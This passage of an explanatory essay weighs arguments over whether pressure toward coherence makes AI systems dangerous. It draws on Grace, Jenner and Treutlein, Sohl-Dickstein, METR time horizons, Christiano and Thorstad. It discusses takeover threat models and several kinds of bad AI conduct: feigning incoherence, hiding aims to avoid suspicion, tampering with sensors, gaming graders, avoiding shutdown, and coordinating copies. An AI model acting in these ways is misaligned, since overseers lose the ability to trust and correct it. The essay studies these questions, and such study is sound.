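|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 2 | 12 |
| Half a point a year | 20 | 120 |

Nobody knows which row or column is closest to the truth. So even if we learn that self-repair, training or competition pushes systems toward coherence, we can conclude little about whether a disaster will follow in any given period.

Grace also describes a world in which the pressure is too weak. In that world, most customers want systems that turn an input into an output in a known way, as an image generator does. Companies that try to build systems without goals do so easily, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. The description of customers looks out of date now that OpenAI and Meta are competing to sell personal agents. But those companies built agents on purpose, so their products are not evidence that training produces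 agents unexpectedly.

Whether a system is dangerous also depends on how far ahead it looks. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in playing better. Likewise, a maximiser has reason to transform the world only if it cares enough about the distant future.

### Solving problems that nobody can solve yet

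In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue for AI risk without relying on utility functions. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. They apply the argument to an AI system and a person together if the system only suggests plans and the person carries them out.

On this view, the danger depends on how hard the objective is. Jenner and Treutlein agree that a system could drive a car across town without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity currently cannot must find a new way to do it. They argue that most new ways will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. A weak pseudo-agent, which doesn't look for new routes to its outcome, couldn't achieve such objectives.

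They also expect people to keep setting harder objectives. For example, a party might safely use AI to place election advertisements, but once the other party has a similar system, winning means beating that system too.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a near-perfect maximiser could be dangerous. But difficulty alone doesn't make an objective dangerous. A system can prove a new theorem, however hard, without manipulating anyone. The argument works better for objectives that depend on what other people do. One of Jenner and Treutlein's examples is preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. They think this is hard enough that a system's plans for it would be catastrophic by default, but they say they are relying on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than quantitative arguments.

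In response to the point about chess, they also argue that if an AI system could take over the world within a year, even a goal that extends only a few years ahead could give it a reason to do so. So the threshold depends on how quickly a takeover could happen, which is also unknown.

A commenter replied that the threshold will also rise. A system that could take over the world of 2022 might fail in a later world, where people have more experience controlling AI and use some systems to keep others in check. Similarly, modern weapons have made individual soldiers far more powerful, but no soldier can take over even a small city alone. Soldiers who attempt a coup have to coordinate in secret, and many coups fail.

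One of the two conceded that their response hadn't dealt with this well. He still thought things could go wrong if AI improved too quickly for people to adapt, or if people owned everything on paper but found it harder and harder to get what they want. If the soldier comparison is right, the danger depends partly on how well many AI systems could coordinate. Tests of one model's preferences don't measure this, and copies of the same model might coordinate much more easily than soldiers do.

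### Capability multiplied by coherence

One commenter on the hot mess research pointed out that an intelligent enough agent can permanently disempower a more coherent rival. Another thought Google was more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable now.

Sohl-Dickstein accepts that smarter systems could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggests this rough formula:

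effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction applied coherently.

Suppose a system has a capability of 100 and applies half of it coherently. Each time its capability doubles, the coherent fraction shrinks to either 80% or 40% of its previous value.

| Doublings | Total capability | Effective capability, fraction shrinks to 80% | Effective capability, fraction shrinks to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
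| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 800 | 205 | 26 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 5,498 | 5 |

The system becomes more effective as long as it keeps more than half of its coherence at each doubling. In the third column, it becomes less coherent every time and still ends up over a hundred times as effective. We can't tell from Sohl-Dickstein's survey which column is more realistic, because it only ranked entities and didn't measure how much they differed. He says researchers can and should measure effective capability directly.

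The formula assumes that incoherent effort is wasted, but it could also work against the outcome the system is pursuing. If 60% of a system's effort pushes toward an outcome and 40% pushes against it, the net push is only 20% of the total effort.

Lapses matter even more in a plan that fails if any step fails. With an independent 1% chance of a lapse at each of 200 steps, the plan succeeds only 13% of the time. If the system notices and repairs 95% of its lapses, the chance of success rises to 90%. So a moderately incoherent system could be dangerous if it can recover from its lapses, but much less so if a single lapse reveals what it is doing.

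Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherence would give people plenty of warning, because it would be obvious at every stage of development. A coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on us. One reader objected that a clever, coherent system could pretend to be incoherent. This doesn't undermine the point about systems that really are incoherent, but it means that a system that looks incoherent could still be the more dangerous, coherent kind.

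A system could also spend effort on becoming more coherent. Suppose it applies 40% of its effort coherently, and each hour spent resolving its conflicts adds one percentage point. With 50 hours for a project, it would do best to spend 5 of them on this and reach 45%. With 100 hours it should spend 30 and reach 70%, and with 1,000 hours it should spend 60 and become fully coherent. This fits a commenter's suggestion that systems with more open-ended aims have more reason to work on coherence early. But the calculation assumes that the system already has one aim by which to judge the results, which is part of what the critics dispute.

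### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

Models are quickly getting better at long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the usual measure. METR times skilled people on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success on a task from how long people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that predicted chance is 50%.

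In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

The 27-hour figure measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The figure is still evidence of long-horizon coherence, because a task counts as long only if it is hard to split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a long task, because each can be solved separately. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers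 the earlier ones.

Nor does a 50% horizon mean that the agent's success is a coin toss. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence for the whole group was

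(⅓ × 0.25) / (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

By this measure, its errors were mostly consistent. But under a pass-or-fail score, repeated failures count as consistent even if the agent goes wrong in a different way each time. METR also normally runs each task only six times, and an agent that can solve a task 10% of the time will fail all six attempts more often than not.

Time horizons are even weaker evidence about whether an agent has stable goals. Each task comes with its own goal, and the test measures only whether the agent achieves it. An agent that does whatever each task requires and carries no goal over to the next could have the same time horizon as one that wants the same thing throughout and does good work to avoid suspicion.

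A takeover would also be very different from the tasks in these tests. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually, and that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration.

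Judgement is another weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in the November update, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These gaps may close, but we can't tell when by counting doublings of the time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

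### Consistent errors from a flawed reward

A system can make the same harmful mistake every time without having coherent preferences, if its training rewards the mistake. In one example, developers scored an agent on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

Hägele and colleagues allow for this by splitting bias into two parts:

bias = (behaviour − what training rewards) + (what training rewards − what developers want).

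They believe the second part was negligible in their experiments, but they worry that it would dominate wherever the reward is flawed, because better models reduce the other sources of error but not this one. In this invented example, both gaps go in the same direction:

| | Weak model | Strong model | Perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between behaviour and reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Gap between reward and intention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
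| Variance | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Total error | 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.04 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |

The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but nearly all of its remaining error comes from consistently pursuing something its developers didn't want. The prediction that AI failures will look like industrial accidents therefore depends on developers choosing good rewards.

How bad a flawed reward is depends on the kind of flaw. Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that some small errors are harmless. Let U be the value of a plan to people and U′ its value according to the reward, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best plan according to the reward and y is the best for people, then

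U(x) ≥ U′(x) − ε ≥ U′(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

Choosing x instead of y loses at most 2ε.

Jenner and Treutlein are more worried about a reward that is right in ordinary cases and completely wrong in a few. For example, a system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check its work, so that everything looks fine. If the reward depends on how things look, tampering could score higher than doing the job properly.

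A system that searches more widely is more likely to find such an exception. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful but gets the highest score. A system that considers 10 random plans will find one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. The system can do this without consistent preferences across all areas of life, as long as it is good at finding plans that score well on its current task.

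Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback, gave a similar warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

This argument doesn't rely on coherence theorems, so Thornley's objections to them don't affect it. A model could have circular preferences about pizza and still learn to cheat on every test. To take over, however, it would also have to keep cheating in new situations and go as far as taking control of whatever determines its score. That would require some consistency of aims, but much less than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms demand.

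### Whether a capable system would go that far

In a June 2026 paper on power-seeking, Thorstad accepts that rewards can be flawed but doubts that the resulting goals would be bad enough to lead a system to disempower humanity. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human control, or care so much about something else that it would give up human control to get it. For instance, a system that values each punctual journey at 1 and the loss of human control at −1,000,000 would accept that loss in exchange for more than a million extra punctual journeys.

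Thorstad argues that the familiar examples of flawed rewards involve simple systems that don't understand what people mean. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Jenner and Treutlein had already answered this kind of argument. A system may know that people don't want what it is doing, but that knowledge won't stop it unless its training has made it care.

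GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what a system would do. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences did not reliably affect how hard they worked, and we should be equally cautious about stated scruples. But the answer does show that a capable model can recognise an obviously terrible plan. Developers might use this ability, for example by having one model check another's plans.

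Other researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, of all the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the possible states of the world, at least as many favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. If an agent's goals are random, as in Tarsney's example, and it can either shut down or enter a room with two possible final states, it avoids shutdown two thirds of the time.

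Thorstad raises three objections:

- **Avoiding shutdown isn't taking over.** An agent that wants to keep its options open may have no reason to disempower people. It could even lose options by doing so, since there would be fewer agents left to interact with.
- **The result depends on how we count.** Suppose we replace the shutdown state with ten harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same reasoning, the agent would now choose to count sheep 10 times out of 12. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all ten as much the same, we can no longer predict its behaviour by counting outcomes.
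- **Training doesn't rearrange values at random.** Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many other crimes to choose from, so most rearrangements of Thorstad's values would favour a crime. That doesn't make Thorstad likely to commit one.

These objections are convincing reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. They apply even to a perfectly coherent agent, so they would still matter if every coherence argument worked. The objection about training is weaker against Christiano's warning, which assumes that training pushes goals in a particular bad direction rather than that goals are random.

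Thorstad also observes that few people want to rule the world. But a commenter on Grace's essay noted that humans have wiped out many species and oppressed one another throughout history without being maximisers. Many species died out because people wanted land or food and gave little thought to the animals in the way. A large difference in ability and too little concern for the weaker side were enough, without any desire for total power. This suggests that AI systems could do great harm while being no more coherent than we are, though it isn't evidence that they will have so little concern for us.

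### Where the two sides disagree

| Claim | Critics' view | Proponents' view | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure toward coherence will make AI dangerous | Nobody knows how strong the pressure is or where the danger starts | Advanced systems will remove any costly inconsistency that people could predict | How much more consistent agents become when they can modify themselves |
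| A system far from maximising utility can still be dangerous | Many useful systems won't look for new and harmful routes to their goals | Reliably solving very hard problems requires new routes, and many of them are harmful | Whether agents in simulations choose harmful solutions when safe ones also work |
| Incoherence will keep very capable systems in check | They will waste effort, undermine themselves and give people warning | Greater capability can outweigh a loss of coherence | How much effective capability changes each time total capability doubles |
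| Success at long tasks is a sign of stable goals | Each test supplies its own goal and has a checkable answer | Long projects require a system to keep its parts working toward one end | Whether an agent pursues the same unintended aim across unrelated tasks |
| Advanced systems will fail in consistent ways | Errors become less consistent as models reason for longer | Flawed rewards and deception can produce consistent failures that current tests miss | How errors change with model size when researchers deliberately use a flawed reward |
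| Gaming the grading will lead to a takeover | Capable models understand what people mean, and cheating on a test is far from seizing power | Understanding what people want doesn't make a system care about it | Whether models that learn to cheat on one kind of task go on to tamper with oversight elsewhere |
| Advanced systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity | The leading arguments don't show that systems would care so little about people | Power helps with most ambitious goals, and training may not instil enough concern for people | Whether agents give up large gains to leave people in control when they believe nobody is watching |
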